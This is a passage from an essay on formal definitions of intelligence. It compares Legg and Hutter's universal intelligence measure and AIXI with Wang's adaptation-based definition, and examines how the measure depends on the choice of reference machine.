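To see how AIXI chooses, suppose first that an agent knew exactly which environment it was in. It could go through every possible future, assume that it would act as well as possible at each later step, average over the observations and rewards that might follow, and take the action with the highest expected total. If *x* stands for an observation together with its reward, and *h* for the history so far, AIXI does the same with ξ in place of the known environment:

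$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(x_t \ldots x_m \mid h,\, a_t \ldots a_m)$$

Each "max" is a choice by the agent, each sum is an average over what the environment might do, and *m* goes to infinity. As the history grows, more weight shifts to the environments that predicted it well, so AIXI learns even though its policy never changes.

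In the thesis, Legg first describes AIXI with discounted rewards, then removes the discount so that AIXI fits the measure exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that AIXI and the measure must use the same reference machine. Under these two conditions, no agent can score higher than AIXI, whatever its hardware. AIXI's top score is not evidence that the measure is right, because Hutter constructed the ranking behind the measure to match AIXI's equations.

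The better evidence for AIXI's ability comes from Hutter's theorems. He proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Legg acknowledges that this is a weak guarantee, since it would hold even if all general agents were bad. Hutter also proved a stronger theorem. If some agent can learn, in every environment of a class, to do as well in the long run as an agent that knew its environment from the start, then a version of AIXI built for that class learns to do so too. Legg shows that many standard problems, such as learning to classify examples, are classes of this kind.

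In other environments even AIXI can fail. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful rewards forever and the other to none, and the agent can't go back after choosing. An agent that knew the environment would always choose correctly, but AIXI has to guess. No general agent could do better, because there is another environment with the doors swapped. The highest possible Υ is therefore well below the score for perfect success in every environment.

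AIXI can also be slow. Suppose that one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward in every cycle and the others never do. Ten bits are enough to identify the button, but an agent that doesn't know which it is has to try them one at a time, and will press about 500 wrong ones on average. Each extra bit doubles the search. Solomonoff's predictor does much better on sequences, where its total expected error grows only in proportion to the complexity of the source. The predictor sees the next digit even when its prediction was wrong, while an agent that presses a wrong button learns only that the reward is elsewhere.

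Nobody knows how people would score on this measure. Legg and Hutter expect a human to find the pattern in very simple environments, but not necessarily in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for the kind of information that comes from human senses. They suggest a person might not score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

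## How the two definitions judge the same systems

Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's as two forms of one idea, that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment. Chen considers this idea one of the closest things researchers have to a consensus. (Chen presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter, but Wang's definition dates from 1995 and theirs from 2005.) Treating the definitions as one idea works for familiar cases, since people both learn and achieve a great deal, while stones do neither. It fails for systems that succeed without learning, or that learn in a way nobody would call thinking.

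### Where complexity and adaptation enter the score

The formula for universal intelligence gives less weight to more complex environments and doesn't include the agent's own complexity. A ten-line program and a ten-million-line program that always choose the same actions therefore get the same score.

The formula has no term for adaptation either. Legg and Hutter expected agents that can't adapt to score badly anyway, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose there are only two environments, each with ten rounds and two actions, A and B. Environment 1 has a complexity of 3 bits and gives a reward of 0.1 for every A. Environment 2 has a complexity of 4 bits and gives a reward of 0.1 for every B. The agent observes only its rewards, so it can't know which environment it is in before it acts.

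| Agent | Reward in environment 1 (weight 1/8) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| Starts with B, switches after a failure | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.175 |
| Starts with A, switches after a failure | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.18125 |

The last agent has the highest possible score here. Any agent makes its first choice blindly, and A is the better guess because environment 1 has more weight. Switching after a failure adds 0.05625 to the score of "always A". Perfect skill in a 20-bit environment would add only about 0.000001, so it would take about 59,000 such environments to match that gain.

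The same thing happens among infinitely many environments. Any environment in which only one of two actions is rewarded has a mirror image in which only the other is rewarded. The mirror image can be written as the original program plus a short instruction to swap the two actions. If that instruction takes five bits, the mirror image has at least a thirty-second of the original's weight, however complex the original is. Unless some signal distinguishes the two environments, a fixed system that does well in one must do badly in the other, while a learner can do fairly well in both.

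If a green light came on in environment 1 and a red one in environment 2, the fixed rule "A on green, B on red" would earn the full 0.1875, slightly more than the learner. But the full set also contains environments with the colours reversed, where this rule would earn nothing.

The amount of adaptation needed for a high score depends on how often environments change. The best agent in the table learns everything it needs from its first action. Suppose we add an 8-bit environment that rewards A in the first five rounds and B in the last five. An agent that sticks permanently with the first rewarded action receives 0.5, and one that switches after every failure receives 0.9. Since the environment's weight is 1/256, continuing to learn adds only about 0.0016 to the score, 1/36 of what learning from the first action added.

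A system can have a high universal intelligence even if it learns mostly early on and then largely stops. If intelligence is the slope of a system's ability over time, as Wang suggests, its intelligence falls towards zero as its ability levels off. The two views also differ on "always A", which never learns anything. Wang would give it no intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula makes learning valuable but doesn't require it, so "always A" still earns 69 percent of the best possible score in the two original environments.

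### A table that behaves like a learner

Someone could in principle write a policy as a table, with a row for every possible history, and build a machine that only looks up its next action. The agent that starts with A and switches after a failure has one possible history before round 1, two before round 2 (the first action succeeded or failed), four before round 3, and so on up to 512 before round 10. Its table needs 1,023 rows, and the machine that uses it also scores 0.18125. A table for 100 rounds would need about 10³⁰ rows.

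A large enough finite table can score as close to the learner as we like, even in environments that go on forever, where it can't cover every history. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward the learner earns after the table runs out shrinks toward zero as the table grows.

The philosopher Ned Block used a machine like this in 1981 to attack the Turing test. Block's machine looks up everything it says in an enormous table of questions and answers. The table would be far too large to build, but it is logically possible, so a machine could converse as well as a person, apparently without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that Block's argument applies equally to their own measure and to any test based only on external behaviour.

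Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. They set out to define the ability to solve a huge range of problems in many environments, and an agent that scores very high on their measure, Υ, has that ability.

Legg and Hutter also answer John Searle's Chinese room argument in terms of performance. Searle imagined a person who produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter say that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it is of no practical concern to them. If it does make a difference, their measure, Υ, partly captures it, because Υ covers performance in every well-defined situation. They treat consciousness, emotion and creativity similarly, and expect creativity, suitably defined,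 to help an agent considerably in difficult environments.

Other people want to exclude the table. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal to extend the Turing test so that a machine must also have a compressed representation of its subject. This is nearly the opposite of requiring complexity, because it favours systems that are small for what they can do.

Requiring complexity wouldn't exclude the table anyway. By Kolmogorov's measure, the table is hardly more complex than the learner it copies, despite its 1,023 rows, because a short program can print every row by applying the learner's rule to each possible history. Requiring adaptivity, in the ordinary sense, wouldn't exclude the table either. It answers A at first and B after a failure, exactly as the learner does and for the same reason, so we could tell them apart only by examining how they work internally.

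Wang has a reason to examine a system's internal workings, although his position is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it sounds. According to *Intelligence as adaptation*, nobody can describe an adaptive system as a function from inputs to outputs, because it may solve the same problem differently at different times. Wang's input is the problem that the system currently faces. Legg and Hutter do define an agent as a function, but its input is everything that has happened to the agent so far.

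A policy also fits Wang's view that initial state and experience can determine a system's lifelong behaviour, because the initial state fixes the policy and experience supplies the history. The two sides can therefore describe learning in the same way. A fixed system is one whose policy depends only on the current observation, while an adaptive system's policy also depends on what happened earlier, in a way that tends to bring more reward.

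The two definitions can still differ on whether the policy is all that matters. Wang formally describes people and computers with three sequences: what the system perceives, its internal states, and what it does. A policy omits the internal states, so it can't show whether a system worked out its answer or had it stored from the beginning. By Wang's definition, a table that already contains the right response to every history has sufficient knowledge, so it is no more intelligent than a program that sorts lists.

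Both reactions to the table are partly right. Someone who needed a problem solved would have no reason to prefer the learner to the table, but the table would teach nothing to people trying to build an intelligent machine, because filling it in requires a learner, or something equally capable, to supply the answers. The LessWrong author, who attributes adaptivity to the process that makes a tool, could call the table a product of intelligence without calling it adaptive.

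### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

Wang's definition requires a system to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter object to this requirement and to three other definitions that mention limits, including Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. They consider adding such limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong".

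If limits on resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition of intelligence needn't mention them, because every system has them. If they are avoidable, requiring them is wrong. Someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines, however impressive, were not intelligent. The example of the rat with human abilities also shows that we don't usually judge intelligence by the resources behind it.

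Legg and Hutter still call it a key goal of AI research to get the most intelligence from a given amount of computation. They object only to making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. They make a similar complaint about W. D. Smith's test, which is limited to problems that computers can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that if a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems too, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

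Wang replies in *Intelligence under restriction*, another section of his online book. He points out that nearly all AI systems have limited resources but are built to pursue only goals for which those resources are *sufficient*. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. If a program needs three seconds to solve a problem, a user who can wait only two gets nothing, and one who waits longer than three gets nothing extra. A system that could handle a shortage would decide for itself what to forget, and would have some answer ready whenever it had to stop.

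This is a good answer to the objection that the condition is unnecessary. Although every machine is finite, many real systems can't manage their own limits, so a definition that requires this ability excludes them.

The rat example isn't an objection to Wang's definition either, because he never says that a system is more intelligent if it uses fewer resources. A rat with human abilities would satisfy his definition just as a human does. The example is a stronger objection to MIRI's working definition, which divides achievement by resources and so would rank the rat above the person.

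An immensely powerful machine is a harder case for Wang. Suppose a board game has 10¹² possible positions and a program can examine a million of them a second. Examining them all would take about twelve days, but the program has one second per move, so it has to judge which positions deserve attention. On a computer a million times faster, it can examine every position in that second and play perfectly. The program has lost no intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure, since it performs at least as well as before, but under Wang's definition the game no longer requires intelligence, because ordinary computation is enough.

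*Intelligence under restriction* accepts this result in general. Wang even thinks it "just fair" that people stop calling a problem "AI" once a program has solved it. Finding the solution takes intelligence, but once the computer has it, its knowledge and resources are sufficient and the word "intelligence" adds little.

Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, which makes this result less strange than it looks. The program on the fast computer still has its methods for choosing what to examine, and could use them again in a larger game. So Wang need only say that the program can no longer show its intelligence in this game, not that the new hardware made it less intelligent. Even a very powerful machine would run short of time or knowledge if its goals were demanding enough.

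AIXI is the exception, since it has unlimited resources by definition and no method for managing a shortage. Legg and Hutter describe it as what might be considered the perfect theoretical artificial intelligence. Wang thinks they hope to judge practical systems by how closely they approximate it. He replies that every theory simplifies, but this one leaves out a defining feature of its subject. He is willing to set aside who gets to use the word "intelligence". His more important objection is that systems with limited resources are fundamentally different from those with unlimited resources, and don't necessarily come to resemble them as their resources grow. For example, a system with little memory has to decide what to forget, but AIXI offers no guidance on this because it considers its entire history at every step.

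Υ also doesn't depend on thinking time. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that needs a thousand years for each action isn't penalized for the delay. Legg and Hutter could reply that the policy to score is the one a machine carries out. If the machine has two seconds to act and needs three, its action in that round is to do nothing, which will lower its reward. That would work for testing a real machine, but hardware speed would then affect the policy, so a faster computer could raise a system's universal intelligence without any change to its program.

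### Money, strength and the edge of the agent

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a billion dollars would seem to make someone much more intelligent. The LessWrong post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* raises this objection to Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition and similar ones. Physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and friends in high places also help people achieve many goals, but we don't usually count them as intelligence.

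A commenter replies that the money belongs to the environment. An agent may be powerful in one environment because of what it owns there. Υ covers many environments, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions to each. A game that starts with a billion dollars and one that starts with nothing are two environments, and every agent has to play both. The same is true of a robot with a strong arm and a robot with a weak one.

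The post doesn't fully accept this. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any country, at any time between 1900 and 2020, which is surely a wide range of environments. Knowing when each American president was born and died is useful much less often, yet we usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. Charisma and strength also seem to belong to the person rather than the surroundings, and a person's intelligence depends on the body too. The commenter answers that charisma might partly be a social skill, which an algorithm can have, but that calling an algorithm physically strong makes no sense.

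The commenter is right about the formula, but the author is right that the sentence excludes wealth only with background assumptions that Legg and Hutter didn't state when they published their collection of definitions. The author suggests that intelligence helps an agent *choose* good plans as well as carry them out, whereas money and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. Someone who wants to do good but has a harmful plan would probably benefit from becoming wiser, but with a billion dollars they might only do more harm.

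Even with the formula, someone has to decide where the agent ends. If an accountant's calculator is part of the agent, the agent is excellent at arithmetic. If the calculator is part of the environment, the agent is just the accountant, who knows which buttons to press. The measure gives each agent a score but doesn't determine which one to test. The same choice arises for a language model that can reread its saved notes.

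Definitions based on adaptation also have this problem. A family that wins the lottery can suddenly solve many problems it couldn't solve before. To avoid calling this a burst of intelligence, Wang would have to measure only the improvement that comes from what the family has learned.

### Behaviour or thinking

Legg and Hutter's definition is behavioural, because it depends only on what an agent does. A cognitive definition refers to the processes that produce the behaviour, such as planning, abstraction or remembering. Wang's is partly cognitive, since we have to know *why* a system changed before we can say that it adapted. Legg and Hutter quote Ricardo Gudwin's definition with approval because it stresses success in many environments, but Gudwin wants to examine a system's architecture and algorithms as well as its results. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent looks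 intelligent on the inside.

An agent may have abilities it doesn't use, which is one reason to want a cognitive definition. A child who finds a puzzle test boring may score badly even if they can solve the puzzles. By the behavioural definition, an agent indifferent to reward has low universal intelligence, even if it could work out how to get the reward. Legg and Hutter accept this, as they do for agents without goals.

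Another reason concerns whether intelligence is always useful. Imagine three versions of a program that differ only in how far they think a problem through. The shallow version overlooks a complication and scores 0.5. The middle version notices the complication but reacts badly to it and scores 0.3. The deepest version also sees how to deal with it and scores 0.8. If these were their average results across all environments, Legg and Hutter's measure would rank the middle version last, although it reasons more thoroughly than the shallow one. More intelligence can never make an agent do worse overall under their definition, because they define intelligence as doing well overall. With a cognitive definition, we could investigate whether better reasoning leads to better results.

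When agents deal with each other, a simple agent could earn more than a clever one that nobody trusts. A merchant, for example, might prefer a partner who is visibly too simple to plan a fraud. A single environment like this poses no difficulty for Legg and Hutter's measure, because it averages an agent's performance across environments. It would matter only if the simple agent did better overall, which seems unlikely because so many environments contain no suspicious partners.

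A behavioural definition can apply to a machine whose workings nobody understands. A cognitive definition that lists approved processes could easily exclude a machine that solved every problem in an unfamiliar way. The behavioural definition is also better suited to comparing finished systems, but engineers would learn more from a cognitive one about what to build, even if the two ranked every agent identically.

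### Six systems compared

The strict version of the LessWrong proposal is a yes-or-no condition, while Υ is a scale with no point at which intelligence begins, and this difference matters for very simple things. Legg and Hutter intend their measure for systems that receive and produce information to achieve goals, which excludes stars. But if someone treated a star's steady light as an action, the star would be an agent that always does the same thing, and it would get some reward, as "always A" does. An ordinary thermostat receives full reward where warmth is rewarded and its switch works normally, and fails where the switch works in reverse.

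The basic learner, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, is awkward for the proposal because it is adaptive but takes only a few lines of code. The complexity condition, which is meant to exclude simple things, therefore excludes it unless the threshold is very low. Padding the learner with unused random digits would make it complex, so by the strict definition it would become intelligent without behaving any differently. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, also learns from experience, and its definition fits on a few lines. No program can run AIXI, so its complexity can't be the length of its shortest program, but by the length of its description it is too simple to count as intelligent.

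| System | Complex and adaptive | Wang's definition | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | No, not adaptive | No | Outside the measure |
| Ordinary thermostat | No, neither | No | Very low |
| Chess program with fixed code | No, not adaptive | No | Very low |
| Lookup table that copies a learner | Same verdict as the learner, judged by behaviour | No, its answers are ready-made | Practically the same as the learner's |
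| Basic learner | Adaptive, but too simple unless padded | Not fully, as it can't manage its own time and memory | Low, but above the chess program |
| AIXI | Adaptive, but too simple by description | No, it assumes unlimited resources | The highest possible |

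## How far the measure depends on its weighting of environments

All the universal intelligence scores so far depend on the choice of reference machine, which Legg and Hutter leave open. An environment counts for more if that machine's programming language describes it more briefly.

### When a constant stops being harmless

Since an interpreter lets each reference machine run the other's programs, two machines *U* and *U*′ can disagree about the complexity of anything by at most the length of the longer interpreter, *c*:

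$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal machine to another changes a string's complexity by at most a constant *c*. If *c* is 1,000 bits, a long string might have a complexity of 5,000,000 bits on one machine and 5,001,000 on another, which hardly matters. Changing the machine also changes the limit on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists have therefore treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

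Universal intelligence, Υ, uses 2⁻ᴷ rather than *K*, so adding a constant to *K* multiplies the weight by a constant. A change of machine can multiply one environment's weight by up to 2ᶜ and divide another's by as much, so their relative weight can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, or about a million when *c* is 10 bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same 4ᶜ limit for weights scaled to add up to 1, and warns that such factors may be large.

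Even a modest difference between programming languages can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. One agent has a value of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and another has 0.3 and 0.8. One programming language has a built-in command for drawing grids, so the maze takes 4 bits to describe and the card game takes 7. Another has a command for shuffling cards, so the maze takes 7 bits and the card game takes 4.

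| Language | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Maze specialist's score | Card specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a grid command | 1/16 | 1/128 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| With a shuffle command | 1/128 | 1/16 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

Neither agent has changed, and each complexity has moved by only three bits, but the order is reversed.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. An agent that did would score at least as high as the other under any choice of language. If two agents act differently at some point, one environment leads them to that point and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's action and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the opposite. Hutter had proved earlier that no agent beats AIXI in every environment in this sense, but the same is true of every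 agent, including one that does nothing.

### Half the weight for one environment

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that for any environment, there is a universal reference machine that gives it half of all the possible weight and leaves as little as we like for all the others. On one such machine, the program "1" runs the favoured environment. Programs that start with one to twenty 0s followed by a 1 do nothing. If a program starts with twenty-one 0s, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary machine would.

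The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with twenty-one 0s added to the front. But the added 0s divide the weight of every other environment by about two million. Suppose the favoured environment is a chess match that Deep Blue always wins and the basic learner, with its table of past rewards, always loses. Deep Blue then scores at least 0.5 and the basic learner less than a millionth, although Legg and Hutter rank the learner higher. Hibbard concludes that the measure needs a constraint on reference machines, because without one it can be biased towards any environment.

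### The fear of hell

In the 2015 paper, Hutter and Jan Leike used a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and scores lie between 0 and 1. They showed that a hostile choice of machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", almost regardless of what happens.

Let ξ be the usual mixture of all environments, weighted by simplicity on some ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it no reward from then on, which they call going to hell. They then mix the two:

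$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small number, say 0.01. This is also a universal mixture, since every environment still has some weight.

As long as an AIXI that uses ξ′ obeys π, it gets the same observations with the same probabilities under ν as under ξ, so nothing it sees can count against ν. It remains 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. If it disobeys, it expects no reward in that case and at most the full reward of 1 in the remaining 1%, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. It will therefore obey whenever it expects more than 0.01 from following π. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a "dogmatic prior".

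A predictor with a bad starting point recovers, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but this agent never takes the action that would prove it wrong. Leike and Hutter give the example of an AIXI that has to predict binary digits but is stuck with a policy that gets only every third one right. Tossing a coin would work better. (An AIXI that cares only about the very next reward escapes, because no threat about the future can deter it.)

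On an ordinary machine, an AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can have a Υ score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. We can also keep the ordinary AIXI and change the measure instead. Suppose we construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If a machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The score then depends almost entirely on the agent's first action. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

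They even construct a machine on which all agents get the same score, if only the first *m* cycles count. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The machine reads the first *m* bits of a program as instructions for scrambling the agent's actions, so that a 1 in the fifth place swaps left and right in the fifth cycle. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

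Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. Their theorems show that bad machines exist but don't show that anyone would pick one by accident, and Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Without such an account, Υ is a family of measures, and a claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another is incomplete until someone names the machine.

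### What happens with equal weights

Hibbard tried giving every environment the same weight, which might seem fairer. This is impossible with infinitely many environments, so he used a finite number. Each environment is a finite state machine, equivalent to a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. All tables with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard also considered environments that never return to an earlier state. He thinks this is true of the physical universe, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

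In that case all agents, from a person to a stone, get the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. Each reward comes from an entry in the table that the agent has never used before. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, then for every table with a 1 in that entry, there is another that differs only in having a 0 there. An agent that has pressed a button ten times and received ten rewards still gets an eleventh in only half of the tables that fit its experience, so learning doesn't raise its score.

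Hibbard's result is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that theorem by pointing out that their measure doesn't weight environments equally, but Hibbard's result shows how much the measure depends on that unequal weighting. Experience helps an agent only if environments in which the past is a guide to the future have extra weight. Learning therefore raises an agent's score under Υ only because Υ gives more weight to environments with short programs.

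### The first hundred bits

Υ favors environments with short programs, so those of at most 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* counts this as an objection to Υ. On this view, an agent could do very badly in every environment that takes longer to describe and still lose very little of its score.

The figure of 100 depends on the machine too. Each environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, but there are infinitely many of them, and their combined weight depends on how the machine encodes programs. On Leike and Hutter's scrambling machine with *m* = 100, every environment's shortest program is longer than 100 bits. Hibbard makes a weaker version of the point that holds for every machine. For any margin of error, some finite set of environments determines the score to within that margin.

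Hibbard also doubts that short programs deserve the most weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as explanations of what an agent has seen. In the formula for Υ, the programs are the environments that test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder, so one could argue that they should count for more. Legg and Hutter would disagree that longer means harder. With infinitely many environments, however, the weights have to shrink towards zero eventually.

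*Intelligence via ultrafilters* adds that a contrived machine could give almost no weight to a whole class of environments, such as those whose first observation is an odd number. If a team used a brilliant agent in those environments and a dull one in the rest, it would score about the same on that machine as the dull agent alone.

### Is Occam's razor a good enough reason?

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject this justification. They find "simplicity" vague and think people mean very different things by it. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say that science finds simple and complex things side by side,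 such as elementary particles and the galaxies made of them.

Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we have chosen a machine, so the charge of vagueness applies to the choice of machine rather than to the formula. Someone has to decide which language is the plain one. Dominitz and Manski also object to picking one hypothesis because it is the simplest. Υ keeps every computable environment and gives each some weight, so it doesn't do this.

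Their main objection, that nothing shows the world to be simple, is harder to answer. In 2007 Legg replied to a blogger who had raised a similar doubt. He argued that individual complex things must be less probable, because there are so many more of them and the probabilities have to add up to 1. He was right that any weighting must shrink towards zero as complexity grows, but it needn't halve with each bit, and it could give the most weight to quite different environments.

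The best defence of the razor doesn't assume that the world is simple. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including the complicated ones. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, states the resulting guarantee that the predictor's loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any rival program by at most the rival's complexity. If the truth takes 500 bits to describe, then favouring simpler hypotheses adds at most 500 bits of loss in total, however long the sequence. Dominitz and Manski themselves mention a related argument by Sterkenburg, from machine learning theory, that also doesn't assume the true hypothesis is simple.

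This is a good answer for predictors but not for Υ. The guarantee works because evidence arrives whatever the predictor does, whereas the dogmatic AIXI shows that an agent may never collect the evidence it needs. A more modest defence of Υ is that people regard 10 as the intelligent continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, so a measure of what we call intelligence should reward the same kind of judgement. That supports some preference for simplicity, but not the choice of a particular machine.

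### Ways to choose a machine

In 2007, Legg and Hutter called their measure unbiased and objective, but conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by limiting the number of internal states and symbols it uses. They expect that switching between simple machines would then make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also report that their ranking of simple agents isn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

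A strict enough limit would exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in. It may not exclude a dogmatic one, because a dogma can be very short. Leike and Hutter worked out the length of the interpreters. If ε is a thousandth, the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program with about 10 extra bits. An interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and "do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be.

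Limiting the machine's size also requires a standard of simplicity for machines, so the same problem arises again. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by rating machines on how easily they can simulate one another. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the ratings never converge. Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. Young proved that such an average is itself an ordinary universal predictor, so we would just have to choose the weights in the average instead of a machine. Limiting the machine's size sacrifices little universality if all small machines give roughly the same results, but Legg and Hutter expect this without having a proof.

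People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that, for prediction, the specific choice matters little provided everyone can settle on one "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it seems the obvious one. An agreed machine would make scores comparable, as an agreed metre does for lengths. But changing the metre scales all lengths by the same factor and keeps their order, while changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents' scores. The choice of machine would therefore decide some of the rankings, even if everyone agreed on it.

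*Intelligence via ultrafilters* drops the weights and compares agents by the set of environments in which each earns more reward, by however small a margin. A mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments count as a majority. This removes the dominance of the first hundred bits. But the choice of ultrafilter can change which agent wins, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down a useful one, because every ultrafilter we can write down makes the result depend on a single environment.

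Legg considered a more worldly solution in his 2007 comments on the blog. He accepted that the reference machine is to some extent a free parameter, and that it matters more for Υ than for prediction. One could allow only machines that reflect the structure of our universe, he wrote, or condition the complexity measure on a database of world knowledge, perhaps Wikipedia. If *w* is the database, an environment's weight becomes

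$$2^{-K(\mu \mid w)}$$

where *K*(μ | *w*) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can consult *w* for free. If chess takes 1,000 bits from scratch but 30 bits as "the game in this article", its weight rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻³⁰, and Deep Blue's skill counts for far more than before.

The measure would then lose most of its universality. Legg pointed out that almost all of the universe is empty space, so a universal measure should give little weight to a world with cats in it. He suggested that anyone who objects to this may want a measure for things on Earth of about human size instead. Such a measure would suit most practical purposes, but it would favour agents that fit our surroundings, and beings elsewhere would have reason to use another database. It would still need a machine to run the programs.

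Hibbard accepts a similar drawback. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers as observations and actions, so that similar situations tend to have similar results, as in the physical world. He sets a minimum program length to stop a few tiny environments from dominating the measure, and a maximum to keep the number of environments finite, so longer programs may even get more weight. He acknowledges that our definition of intelligence depends on intuitions we developed by using our minds in the physical world.

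A recent test in *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) comes close to Legg's idea, using language models as reference machines for problems in which the solver has to continue a sequence. The length of a description depends on the probability the model assigns to its words, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The sequence "William I, William II, Henry I" is simple because "the kings and queens of England" describes it in a few common words. On a bare Turing machine, the list would need a long description. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture, and suggests changing the model to suit other cultures.

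Here, too, the choice of reference machine affects the order of the systems tested. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated accuracy falls to one third at a difficulty of 105 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94 bits. With Phi-4, the figures are 97 and 125 bits, which puts Gemini ahead. Part of the change may come from the problems, since different ones qualified under each machine (51 under Qwen3-14B and 38 under Phi-4). The broad pattern changes less, and the two weakest of the twelve models are far behind the rest with either machine.

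### Does "complexity plus adaptivity" avoid the problem?

*The harnessing of complexity* doesn't mention a reference machine or any weighting of environments. But it defines complexity as the amount of information needed to describe a system, and that amount depends on the language of the description. A threshold in bits is therefore meaningful only if the reference machine, which fixes the language, is specified. For example, if a system must have at least 10,000 bits to count as complex, a language with a one-letter command for the chess engine Sunfish makes Sunfish too simple, while a clumsier language might make it complex enough.

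Adaptivity needs a weighting whenever a system has more than one thing to get better at. Suppose a delivery robot spends a year in a city. Its share of on-time deliveries rises from 60 to 90 percent in the city but falls from 80 to 40 percent in the countryside. If both places count equally, the robot has become worse, with its average falling from 70 to 65 percent. If the city counts three times as much, the robot has improved from 65 to 77.5 percent. Almost any lasting change would count as adaptive if improvement at anything were enough, and hardly any learner would qualify if improvement at everything were required.

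The proposal escapes the problem when a system has one agreed goal, because we can then judge adaptation directly. Whether a thermostat gets better at having the house warm by seven o'clock doesn't depend on a programming language or on any other environment. But Legg and Hutter could judge performance at one agreed goal just as directly. Their difficulties begin when they combine many goals into a single score. The proposal mostly avoids those difficulties by not attempting a score, and where it has to balance goals against each other, it leaves the weights to the reader's intuition.

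Attempts to define adaptation exactly can reintroduce the constant. François Chollet's formal definition of intelligence includes a "generalization difficulty", a fraction between 0 and 1. It divides the information that a system still needs for a task's solution after training by the information in the whole solution. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) gives an example where these are 1 bit and 100 bits, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to every complexity, the difficulty of the same task becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which limits differences between complexities but not their ratios.

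## Formal definitions that make adaptation a separate term

An exact definition of intelligence as "complexity plus adaptivity" has to specify which complexity counts toward intelligence. The most direct definition would multiply a system's Kolmogorov complexity by the rate at which it improves, but a programmer could then double the product by attaching random digits that the system never reads.

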